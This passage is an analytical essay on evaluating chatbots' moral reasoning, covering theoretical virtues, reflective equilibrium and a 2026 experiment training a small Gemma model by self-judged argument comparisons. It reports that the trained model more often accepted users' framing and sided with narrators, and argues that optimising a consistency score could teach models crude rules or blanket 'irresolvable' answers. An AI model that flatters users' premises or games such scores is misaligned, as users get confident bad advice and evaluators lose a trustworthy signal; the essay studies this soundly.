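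Two chatbots could be equally consistent and answer the same range of questions, while one reasons from well-being alone and the other from seven duties. If simplicity counts, the first would score higher, whatever either of them says about a case. A chatbot that reasoned like a particularist would do worse still, because it would have no general principles. Scoring simplicity might also reward a leaning that language models already have, since the models in *MoReBench* did best with Bentham's act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology.

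An evaluator who gives marks for simplicity sides against Ross, who would deny that simplicity is a sign of good moral reasoning. A defender of the scorecard could reply that a fair test needn't give everyone the same mark, since an arithmetic exam favours people who can add and is still fair. But this comparison assumes the point in dispute, that simplicity is a sign of good moral reasoning in the way that correct sums are a sign of good arithmetic.

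External consistency tends to help the other side, because it favours established opinion. The philosopher Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), argues that agreement with accepted theories is a guide to truth only if those theories are true, and that people satisfied with the status quo will be the ones who insist on it. In the 1870s, some prominent doctors warned that hard study damaged women's health. An adviser graded on agreement with those doctors would have lost marks for encouraging a young woman to go to university.

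This objection applies to some parts of external consistency more than others. A chatbot that says vaccines cause autism is wrong about a well-tested fact, so a utilitarian and a follower of Ross have the same reason to mark it down. They share much less reason to mark down a chatbot for departing from common moral opinion, which utilitarians have often thought mistaken.

Simplicity is biased towards revisionary theories, and external consistency is biased towards familiar ones. Whether these biases cancel out depends on the weights given to the two virtues, and an evaluator would have to know how far common opinion is mistaken to choose the right weights.

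### Longino's alternative list

The second premise says that supporters of rival theories accept the virtues. Longino shows that even in science, where Kuhn's list originated, people have worked with a different one. She collected these criteria from feminist writing about the sciences:

- Empirical adequacy: the theory agrees with observations, as in Kuhn's accuracy.
- Novelty: the theory departs from accepted theories, or explains things that scientists have neglected.
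- Ontological heterogeneity: the theory treats different kinds of things as equally real and important, without reducing them to one kind or ranking them against a standard type.
- Mutuality of interaction: the theory describes things as influencing each other. An account of fertilisation in which an active sperm acts on a passive egg fails this test, and misses much of what the egg does.
- Applicability to human needs: the research can help to reduce hunger or illness, for example.
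- Diffusion of power: people can use the research, or take part in it, without rare expertise or expensive equipment.

Novelty conflicts with external consistency, and heterogeneity conflicts with simplicity. Longino illustrates the second conflict with standard economic models, which treat a household as a single actor run by its head, whose interests are assumed to match those of the other members. This keeps the theory simple but leaves out any conflict between a husband and wife over money. A theory that gives them separate interests is more complicated and may fit the observations just as well. Longino says simplicity could rule out the more complicated theory only if simpler theories were more likely to be true, and that believing this requires grounds for thinking the world is simple.

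The same choice comes up in moral advice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad when her elderly father depends on her. One answer converts everything into well-being and compares the totals. Another treats her debt to her father, her promise to the employer and her own ambitions as different kinds of consideration with no common measure. An evaluator who values simplicity will prefer the first, and one who values heterogeneity will prefer the second, even if both answers are consistent and reach the same conclusion.

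Longino argues that either list of virtues, hers or Kuhn's, needs a defence that fits the context. Hers may seem more political, because she calls its virtues feminist on the grounds that they help to reveal power relations between men and women. But she doesn't claim that feminists must adopt them, or that Kuhn's criteria always do harm. The household example supports her argument in the case of simplicity, because the simpler model hid a conflict of interest without anyone mentioning politics.

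Her argument is much weaker against accuracy, which is on both lists, and against internal consistency. She calls internal consistency "fairly universally accepted", at least if it means only that a theory doesn't contradict itself.

### Internal consistency as common ground

An evaluator could therefore set aside the other virtues and claim neutrality only for internal consistency. Utilitarians, Kantians, followers of Ross and particularists can all object if a chatbot says an act is both wrong and not wrong.

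But this rules out very little. Most interesting tests also check whether a model treats like cases alike, and moral theories disagree about which cases are alike. Suppose a man can give his spare concert ticket to either of two friends, who would enjoy it equally. In one version he has promised it to the first friend, who has forgotten the promise, and in the other he has promised nothing. If the consequences are the same, an act utilitarian will say that he may give the ticket to either friend in both versions. A follower of Ross will say that in the first version he ought to keep his promise. If a chatbot gives different verdicts on the two versions, a utilitarian evaluator will consider it inconsistent, while an evaluator who follows Ross will think it has taken the promise into account.

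Moral dilemmas cause a similar dispute. Zhao notes that a theory with a single clear principle is probably consistent, whereas common-sense morality recognises many duties that sometimes conflict. If an evaluator counts every unresolved conflict of duties as an inconsistency, the consistency test also favours theories with one principle.

### Whether the virtues presuppose moral truths

Zhao raises a different worry, that the usual reason for caring about the virtues depends on there being moral truths. Contradictory verdicts can't both be true, and according to his Bayesian argument, simple theories are more likely to be true under certain assumptions. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can't use either reason. Zhao defines moral realism broadly enough to include moral truths that depend on human attitudes, so it leaves out only error theorists, who think all moral claims are untrue,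 and non-cognitivists, who think moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts.

Joe Carlsmith observes that even philosophers who deny that there are moral truths often fit principles to their intuitions as if the intuitions were imperfect evidence of something underlying them.

Anti-realists could say instead that consistent, simple theories are more practical. Zhao doubts that convenience is the right kind of reason for a moral belief, and also objects that it gives no way to make trade-offs. A realist can ask whether a gain in simplicity raises the probability that a theory is true by more than a loss of fit with existing judgments lowers it. An anti-realist has no common scale for comparing ease of use with fit, so perhaps simplicity should only break ties. Simple theories, such as utilitarianism, also aren't always easier to use.

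Kagan's objection to "dangling distinctions" might provide a moral reason for wanting simplicity. These are distinctions that we treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why. A slaveholder might find that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped, but the match doesn't justify the principle. Kagan concludes that we should reject distinctions that nothing deeper supports, and he applies this to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

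Zhao considers a version of the ban based on fairness. If I blame Tom for breaking a promise and excuse Jane for doing the same, I owe them an explanation of the difference. If every distinction needs a broader one behind it, we should end up with a small set of basic distinctions, and so with a theory that is fairly simple and deep. Zhao has three objections:

- On reflection, most people accept some distinctions that have no deeper explanation, such as the one between friends and strangers.
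- Many people are surer that drowning someone is worse than letting them drown than they are of any general ban on unexplained distinctions.
- Explanations have to stop somewhere. Kagan's own theory relies on an unexplained distinction between doing the most good and doing less.

The third objection seems the most serious. Kagan could answer that one unexplained distinction is better than five, but that appeals to simplicity, which the ban was supposed to justify. We also have plenty of reasons to reject the slaveholder's principle besides its lack of a deeper explanation, so it is a poor guide to the general case. An evaluator who marked a chatbot down for every unexplained distinction would penalise followers of Ross more than consequentialists, for a reason that Ross's followers need not accept.

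Someone could also pursue simplicity as a matter of taste. Jonathan Bennett, for example, said he wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao thinks it would be wrongfully self-assertive to condemn other people because of such a preference, much as it would be to insist on a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. An evaluator whose scores affect which chatbot millions of people use has even less justification for relying on personal taste.

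Quasi-realists give a more ambitious answer. They think that moral claims express attitudes but that we may still call them true, because "it is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "lying is wrong". If they can also make sense of probabilities for moral claims, they can use the Bayesian argument for simplicity without believing in moral facts as realists understand them.

Zhao doubts that they can. The strength of disapproval already seems to represent how wrong an act is, so it can't also represent how confident we are. For example, someone may be certain that stealing a pen is slightly wrong but unsure whether eating meat is very wrong. One proposed solution is to treat confidence as a lack of ambivalence. The Bayesian argument would still need degrees of belief in one moral claim given another, and a reason why these attitudes should obey the rules of probability. Zhao admits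 that quasi-realists may find a way.

These difficulties matter less for testing chatbots than for choosing a moral theory. An evaluator can object to contradictory advice because it is useless to the person who asked for it. But this practical reason doesn't justify preferring fewer principles, because a user is no worse off if good advice comes from seven duties instead of one.

### Criteria and background facts

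Norton objects to Kuhn's word "values" partly because it suggests a free choice. His example is a pacifist and a militarist, who may eventually have nothing left to argue about. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, he also objects that we want values for their own sake, whereas scientists should want a criterion because it leads them towards the truth.

A course page from the University of Pittsburgh (2011) points out that members of a crazy cult may also have stable values for settling disputes about doctrine, and may argue about them with great care. Nothing in Kuhn's account explains why scientists find out about the world and the cult doesn't. The neutrality argument has a similar problem, because even if every evaluator of chatbots accepted the same criteria, that wouldn't show that the criteria pick out good moral reasoning.

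Mohammadian, in *Virtues of 'values' and 'virtues'*, defends the old labels "value" and "virtue". He thinks that having these features can be part of the aim of science, so scientists may want them for their own sake. He also denies that people choose moral values as freely as Norton suggests. If a militarist said that killing was simply good, we would call him irrational or corrupt rather than say he had different values. This seems right, so calling a criterion a "value" needn't imply that people can choose whichever criteria they like. But his argument doesn't tell us which criteria to use for moral reasoning.

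Norton argues that a good appeal to simplicity in science stands in for background facts. Suppose you see a line of bird prints on a beach, alternating left and right. You assume that one bird made them, not two one-legged birds hopping in step. Further on, the sand is covered in tracks. The simplest hypothesis is still that one bird made them all, but you assume there was a flock. In both cases, you rely on what you know about birds. People who say they chose the simpler hypothesis for the first track leave out the fact that one-legged birds are rare.

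Steel (2005) disputes this picture even for science, arguing in *The Facts of the Matter* that the main disagreements about inductive reasoning depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, which material facts don't settle.

If Norton is right, though, an appeal to simplicity in ethics needs a fact to support it, like the facts about birds. Sometimes there is one. Suppose a committee wrote a hospital's consent rules to protect patients' choices, and a case comes up that the rules don't mention. A simple principle about patients' choices that fits the existing rules is a good guide to the missing rule, because we know the rules share a purpose. A tax code, by contrast, results from decades of bargaining between people with different purposes, so a simple principle that fits most of its clauses might well be wrong about the next one.

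The question is whether morality is more like the consent rules or the tax code. Moral naturalists might appeal to the simplicity of nature, but according to the Pittsburgh course page, the world is not simple. Zhao cites research suggesting that ordinary moral judgment comes from a complex system that responds to many features of a situation. This is some evidence that no short list of principles would reproduce our judgments. Whether it is also evidence about moral truth depends on how closely moral truth follows human attitudes. If all wrongs had a single source, we would have reason to expect morality to be simple, but whether they do is what Ross and the utilitarians disagree about.

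### What evaluators can share

Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what an evaluator wants to do. The table shows what people with different moral theories would have to agree on before using each virtue to rank chatbots, and what they could use it for without that agreement.

| Virtue | What they must agree on to rank chatbots | What they could use it for without agreeing |
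|---|---|---|
| No contradictions about a single case | Almost nothing | Finding advice that nobody could follow |
| Treating like cases alike | Which differences are irrelevant | Testing differences that every theory ignores, such as the order of the options |
| Agreement with well-tested facts | The facts | Finding advice that relies on false claims |
| Agreement with received moral opinion | That received opinion is mostly right | Describing how conventional a model is |
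| Scope | Which questions are moral | Showing users where a model's principles run out |
| Simplicity | That good moral reasoning uses few principles | Describing how a model reasons |
| Fruitfulness | Which surprising verdicts are discoveries | Collecting suggestions for people to debate |

Evaluators can also test a model against a theory they reject. Nokhiz and colleagues look for contradictions within one ethical tradition at a time. Their design has problems, but the idea suits evaluators who disagree about ethics. If a Kantian asks a chatbot for Kantian advice, a utilitarian can check whether the chatbot gives it.

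The utilitarian and the follower of Ross could do much of their grading together. They could reword cases, check the chatbot's factual claims, and agree on which details should make no difference. They could even agree that the chatbot reasons from a single principle, though the utilitarian would probably approve and the follower of Ross would want to know what it had left out.

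## Accuracy and the limits of coherence

Kuhn thought accuracy came closer than his other criteria to settling which theory to accept, but ethics has no measurements to check a theory against. An evaluator who has found a chatbot's moral judgments consistent still needs a way to tell whether they are good. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgment. The evaluator then has to decide which human judgments to use.

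### What could replace observation

The usual candidates are considered judgments. John Rawls wanted people to make them under good conditions. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, sums these up as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The person should be reasonably well informed, shouldn't be frightened or upset, and shouldn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly.

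These would be sensible rules for the people who label test cases. A crowd worker with ten seconds to decide whether a daughter may move her father into a care home isn't following them. But the rules only restrict how someone judges, so a calm, well-informed person with nothing at stake can follow them and still be confidently wrong.

The rules can also exclude good judgments. A woman who has just visited a factory farm may be upset because she has noticed something that calmer people overlook. Knight gives the example of a man with far-right views who still feels a faint pull towards equality. If only confident judgments count, he has to leave out the ones that might have improved his outlook.

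In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt propose dropping the entry conditions and letting people discard distorted judgments later, as they adjust judgments and principles to each other. That could work for a philosopher who spends years revising a theory. It suits a benchmark less well, because there may be no later chance to correct the labels once its designers have fixed them.

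An evaluator could test a model only on cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether someone may set fire to a dog for fun. A model that gets these wrong almost certainly has a serious fault, but getting them right is weak evidence that it will get harder cases right. Agreement on such cases also doesn't help much in choosing between moral theories, because philosophers built the main theories to fit them. And nearly everyone can be mistaken, as they were for centuries about whether it was wrong for a husband to rape his wife.

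Expert opinion would cover harder cases, but it is unclear who the experts are. Knight cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Philosophers' judgments may also depend on their theories. A utilitarian's judgment that it is fine to push the man off the footbridge, for example, is hardly independent support for utilitarianism.

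For this reason, Baderin proposes using the public's judgments about particular cases, but not its theories. Knight adds that a philosopher who does this can still reject what the public thinks. An evaluator could do the same, but would need a reason for each rejection, and people with different moral theories would offer different reasons.

Any set of moral judgments an evaluator chooses as an answer key will contain some errors, so accuracy against the key is an imperfect measure of moral judgment. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a perfect moral judge would score 90%, while a model that had learned to predict what the key's writers would say could score 100%.

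### Checking a model against its teachers

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including advice columns, sermons, philosophy papers and arguments on Reddit. Developers then commonly train them further on people's ratings of their answers. So when a model's moral judgments match those of humans, they match the judgments of the sort of people whose writing and ratings it was trained on.

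Agreement between a model and a panel is good evidence that they are right only if either could have been wrong without the other. Suppose the panel is right about 90% of yes-or-no moral questions, and so is the model, which makes its mistakes independently. When they agree, the chance that they are both right is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. But if the model has only learned to say what the panel would say, comparing their answers is like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true, an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. The model and the panel then always agree, and the chance that they are right is still 90%.

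People learn their moral views from others too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a person can also learn what being lied to is like, or watch a friend suffer because of a rule that everyone calls fair and come to doubt the rule. It is an open question whether a language model has any comparable source of moral knowledge apart from what people have written about such experiences.

New test cases reduce the problem but don't remove it. An unpublished story can't be in the training data, but the attitudes people bring to it can be. If a model has learned that people disapprove of betraying friends, it can predict their verdict on a betrayal nobody has written about before.

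Agreement with human judgments can still show that a model understands common moral opinion, which an adviser needs to do. Disagreement is also useful, especially on easy cases, because a model trained on so much writing about cruelty has clearly gone wrong if it approves of burning a dog. But a high score for agreement isn't independent evidence that the human judgments are correct.

### Caligula

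Accuracy is hard to establish, and coherence, meaning consistency together with mutual support among judgments and principles, does not guarantee it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about the world, his plans fit together, and nothing else he values gives him a reason to stop.

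This Caligula would do well on most of Kuhn's criteria. He gives the same verdict however a tester words the question. He needs only one principle, and it covers every case in which someone could suffer. The principle might even be fruitful, in that he can use it to find opportunities for cruelty that other people miss. An evaluator can mark him down only by relying on a moral judgment he doesn't share, that torture is wrong.

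Some philosophers deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to the Categorical Imperative, Kant's basic moral principle, and so to treating other people as ends. If they are right, Caligula contradicts himself, but a flip test wouldn't reveal this because his verdicts never flip. An evaluator would have to accept a disputed Kantian argument before counting him as inconsistent.

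Hare's requirement that people treat like cases alike doesn't stop Caligula from endorsing torture. He has to accept that someone else with his tastes ought to torture him, but he can accept that. Hare used the word "fanatics" for people who stick to an ideal even when it would do them such harm, and he didn't think logic alone could refute them.

Sharon Street, who denies that moral truth is independent of what people value, accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and that he would have reason to torture people. She also raises a problem for those who think he is simply mistaken. If moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's values, most of the many possible coherent outlooks must be wrong, so assuming ours is right looks like assuming we hold a winning lottery ticket.

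The comparison with a lottery depends on how likely each outlook was to be right in the first place. We give every ticket the same chance because we know how lotteries work, but nothing similar requires us to give Caligula's outlook the same chance as one that condemns torture. This seems a fair reply, though it means trusting some moral judgments from the start, as evaluators must also do to mark Caligula's outlook down on any grounds.

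### Huckleberry Finn

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) describes someone with the opposite problem. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm, and his conscience torments him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't do it and tells them the man is white.

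Huck doesn't conclude that slavery is wrong. He thinks he has done wrong and was too weak to do right. His conduct contradicts his principles and is much better than they are.

Huck Finn could remove the contradiction by giving up either the principle or Jim. Either choice would fully satisfy a consistency test. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out and praised them for going through with it. Himmler let terrible principles override whatever sympathy he had, and he was the more consistent of the two. Bennett concludes that people should use their sympathies to check their principles, although sympathy can also mislead them.

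The same thing could happen when developers correct a chatbot. Suppose a model states that employees must always follow company policy, but approves of a warehouse worker who left her post to help a colleague who had fainted. A tester would be right to report the inconsistency. If the developer then trains the model to apply its principle in every case, the inconsistency disappears, but the model tells the next worker in that situation to stay at her post.

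### Outrageous starting points

Reflective equilibrium requires more than consistency, because people have to look for principles behind their judgments and revise whatever doesn't fit. In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that it could still lead someone to an appalling moral view. Their example is a man who judges, calmly and with complete confidence, that he is morally required to kill a few people at random when he is in a crowd. He judges the same way about every crowd and finds a principle that yields all these verdicts. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments don't exclude his judgment, because they don't restrict its content. Since his principle already fits his judgments, the need for fit gives him no reason to change either.

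One could rule out the killer at the start by admitting only judgments that people are justified in holding. But then he is ruled out by that restriction, not by reflective equilibrium. Knight says that most supporters of the method reject such a restriction anyway, because they think people should work out what counts as justified during the process, while considering all the relevant theories.

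Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, think that critics often expect too much. No account of justification can turn arbitrary starting points into sensible results, and a person can be justified in believing something false. But they accept that a good account should help people find and correct beliefs that they aren't justified in holding, and they give several reasons to think reflective equilibrium does so:

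- It requires judgments and principles to support each other as well as to avoid contradiction.
- In its wide form, it also requires support from background theories, including theories about which sources of judgment to trust.
- It requires the principles to be systematic, which Beisbart and Brun explain partly by Kuhn's criteria, and this gives people further reasons to revise their judgments.
- Some starting points may never lead to an equilibrium, in which case the method justifies nothing.

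They illustrate the role of background theories with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails. A gambler may have a principle that fits all his judgments about coins, but if he is justified in accepting probability theory, he has a reason to give that principle up. The killer might have a similar reason to give up his conviction. He might learn from psychology that it comes from a brain injury, and he may already distrust other beliefs with similar causes.

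But the killer may not have to hold any belief that does for him what probability theory does for the gambler. If he thinks brain injuries sometimes give people moral insight, the diagnosis won't change his mind. Knight compares someone like him to a scientist who follows the correct procedures but will not give up creationism. That is a reasonable defence of the method, since we don't blame scientific procedure for the scientist's creationism. But other scientists can show fossils to the creationist, whereas the killer's critics can offer him mostly their own moral judgments.

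Beisbart and Brun's most important reply is that coherence isn't supposed to justify anything on its own. Some of the judgments that survive to the end must also have independent credibility, meaning they are believable to some degree apart from how well they fit with the rest. Coherence can only increase credibility that is already there.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose two judgments support each other so closely that they must be right or wrong together, and each, taken separately, has a probability p of being right. If their errors are independent, then once we learn that they agree, the probability that both are right is

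$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

If each judgment is correct with probability p = 0.7, two that agree have about an 84% chance of both being correct, so agreement makes each more believable. At p = 0.5 the chance is 50%, and agreement changes nothing. At p = 0.3 it falls to about 16%, so two judgments from a source that is usually wrong are less believable when they agree than either was alone.

This reply deals with the random killer if his judgments have no independent credibility. Beisbart and Brun don't say which judgments have independent credibility, because they think that is a matter for theories of perception, memory, intuition and so on. But they think normal people can tell reasonably well which of their own beliefs are credible. In ethics, though, people disagree about which beliefs are credible, as Huemer and Portmore do about intuitions. So the reply may save reflective equilibrium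 as an account of justification, but it concedes the point that matters most to an evaluator, which is that someone who knows only that a chatbot's judgments are coherent doesn't know whether coherence has raised their credibility or whether they had none to raise.

### An experiment in arguing well

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, provides some evidence that a model can be consistent without judging well. The researchers wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments, assuming that a model that argues better will also judge better.

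They began with dilemmas from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted 185 dilemmas and translated each into logic as a situation and two duties. A program then checked that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The check applies only to the translation, so it can't show that the model understood the novel, or that the duties are equally weighty. (The extraction prompt's own example, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail. Its description of the situation already says that he stole the bread, so he can't fulfil the duty not to steal.)

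The researchers trained a small version of Gemma 4, with about 4.5 billion effective parameters. For each dilemma they made five prompts, each asking the model to argue from a different ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, which gave 780 prompts in all. The training worked like this:

1. The model wrote eight answers to a prompt.
2. The same model compared every pair of answers and chose the better argument, considering logic, persuasiveness and how well the argument would help to resolve the issue.
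3. It made each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the winners, with a penalty for answers longer than the others in their group.

Training adjusted only the answer a user would see, not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Training covered the full set of prompts twice.

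To test whether a model can be trusted to mark its own work, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its preferences with people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. When the untrained model chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time. It did little better than chance when people had hardly any preference, and agreed 93.3% of the time when their preference was strongest. But no human judged the arguments the model itself wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that these got better.

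The model's answers grew from about 780 words to 1,078. It used "must" and "should" more, even allowing for the extra length, and it used "because" less. It stated obligations more readily, whichever ethical framework it was arguing from.

### What improved and what didn't

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three existing benchmarks. On 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% of the time after.

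Results were less encouraging on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of everyday advice posts. When a conflict was presented from each party's point of view, the rate at which a model sided with the narrator both times barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. The share of replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. On MORABLES, where models choose the moral of a fable from five options, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

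The researchers also tried a method that takes far fewer resources. Instead of training the model, they put four worked examples at the start of each prompt. In one version they chose the examples at random, and in another they chose examples that showed the behaviour they wanted, such as not siding automatically with the narrator. The table shows the results, in percentages except for the last row.

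| Measure | Untrained | Random examples | Chosen examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flips, ambiguous cases | 14.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Order flips, clear cases | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sides with both narrators | 45.3 | 48.8 | 26.8 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 81.4 | 29.0 | 7.5 |
| Clear cases called irresolvable (of 587) | 5 | 103 | 32 | 3 |

The random examples are perhaps the best evidence for the paper's title. They reduced order flips on ambiguous cases more than training did, but with the same kind of prompt, the model accepted the user's framing in four out of five posts and called 103 clear cases irresolvable. Part of the improvement may come from the model's tendency to call dilemmas irresolvable, because giving that answer in both orders counts as consistent.

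The chosen examples did better, reducing both order flips and siding with the narrator, so the second problem can be reduced. But they also raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

### Consistency against consistency

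The paper treats order flips as a measure of consistency and the other three results as measures of validity, meaning whether a judgment holds up against the user's premises and matches the reference moral. Siding with whoever tells the story doesn't fit that division well. If two sisters quarrel over a diary and a model tells each that she was right and her sister was wrong, the verdicts contradict each other, and an evaluator can see this without knowing who was right. So the experiment found, in part, that one kind of consistency improved while another stayed the same.

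Some of the 45% may not be contradictions. If the model tells each sister only that she did nothing wrong, both answers could be true, because some conflicts are nobody's fault. An evaluator could check by asking the model to judge both parties each time.

The framing result concerns validity, but it is harder to measure. ELEPHANT counts accepting the user's framing as a failure, although that framing is sometimes sound. Each version of the model also scored its own replies, so a change in scoring could look like a change in the replies. When a larger Gemma model scored both sets, it found a rise from 54.3% to 58.6%, which supports the direction of the change. But the untrained model had scored its own replies at 5%, compared with the larger model's 54.3%, so the two evidently applied different criteria for accepting a framing.

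Only the fable score compares the model's answers with something outside the model and the user's story. Even that score depends on each fable having one correct moral. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant refuses to feed a grasshopper that sang all summer and begs for food in winter. The traditional moral is to prepare for hard times, but a reader could reasonably take it as a story about meanness. Picking the expected moral also partly tests reading comprehension. A fall of three percentage points may therefore mean that the model became slightly worse at interpreting stories, and it is weak evidence that the model's advice to a user would be worse.

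The researchers repeated the experiment twice, once with dilemmas that a model had invented and once also training the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Both times, order flips stayed about as low as in the main experiment, and the model sided with the narrator more often, by 4.6 percentage points in the first version and 3.7 in the second. Training the reasoning recovered about two of the three points lost on fables. These results make it less likely that the difference between order flips and everything else was a fluke, though the researchers ran each version only once, on one small model.

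Even the reduction in order flips applied only to moral verdicts. When the trained model went back to comparing pairs of human-written arguments, its choice changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. Testing only the moral dilemmas would have wrongly suggested that the model had become less sensitive to order in general.

### How much error a flip reveals

A flip shows that something is wrong, whereas a steady answer doesn't show that anything is right. Suppose every dilemma has exactly one right answer, and a tester asks about each one twice, with the options in opposite orders. If the verdicts differ, at least one of them is wrong. If they match, they are either both right or both wrong. A flip rate of f therefore limits the share of wrong verdicts, E, only as follows:

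$$\frac{f}{2} \le E \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

With the untrained model's flip rate of 14.3%, between 7% and 93% of its verdicts could be wrong. After training, with a flip rate of 6.6%, the range is 3% to 97%. Halving the flip rate reduced the amount of error that the test can prove, but it also raised the amount that the test can't rule out. (On genuinely ambiguous dilemmas there may be no single right answer, and then even the lower limit doesn't hold.)

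In practice, evaluators know more about a model than its flip rate. Modern models handle easy cases well, so nobody thinks 97% of their moral verdicts are wrong. If a model is already a fairly good judge, making it more consistent may remove some careless mistakes. But the reason to expect that improvement comes from the easy cases, where the evaluator has a view about the right answer, not from the flip rate.

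### Training on a consistency score

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded good arguments, and order flips fell as a by-product. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded consistency itself. There is good reason to expect the consistency score to lose value in that case, because a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

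A consistency score is informative because models that judge well tend to be consistent, and many models that judge badly aren't. Suppose 20 out of 100 models judge well. If 90% of the good models and 20% of the bad ones pass a consistency test, then 18 good and 16 bad models pass, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being good. Now suppose developers train all 100 models on the test, without otherwise improving their judgment, until 95% of each group pass. Then 19 good and 76 bad models pass, so a model that passes has a 20% chance of being good, the same as a model picked at random.

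Bad models can pass a consistency test because there are many ways to be consistent. A model might learn to ignore the order of the options, which is what the developer wanted. It might instead learn to call every close case irresolvable, to permit everything, or to apply a crude rule, such as always siding with the employer. A developer who trains on the consistency score alone has no control over which of these the model learns, and a crude rule may well be easier to learn than good judgment.

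Training for consistency can also remove a useful warning. A woman who asks an erratic chatbot the same question twice may get opposite answers and decide to ask a friend instead. If training has made the chatbot's answers consistent but no better, she gets the same bad advice both times, probably with more confidence. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues similarly note that their own model accepts users' premises more readily than before, which a developer who checked only its consistency would miss.

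Developers should still try to fix contradictions, because opposite answers to the same question are bad for users whatever causes them. But a developer who trains on one kind of consistency needs to test others, such as whether the model gives both sisters the same account of who was at fault. The tests should include pairs of cases in which the verdict ought to change, and easy cases with known answers. Evaluators would also need to keep writing new cases, because developers can train on the old ones.
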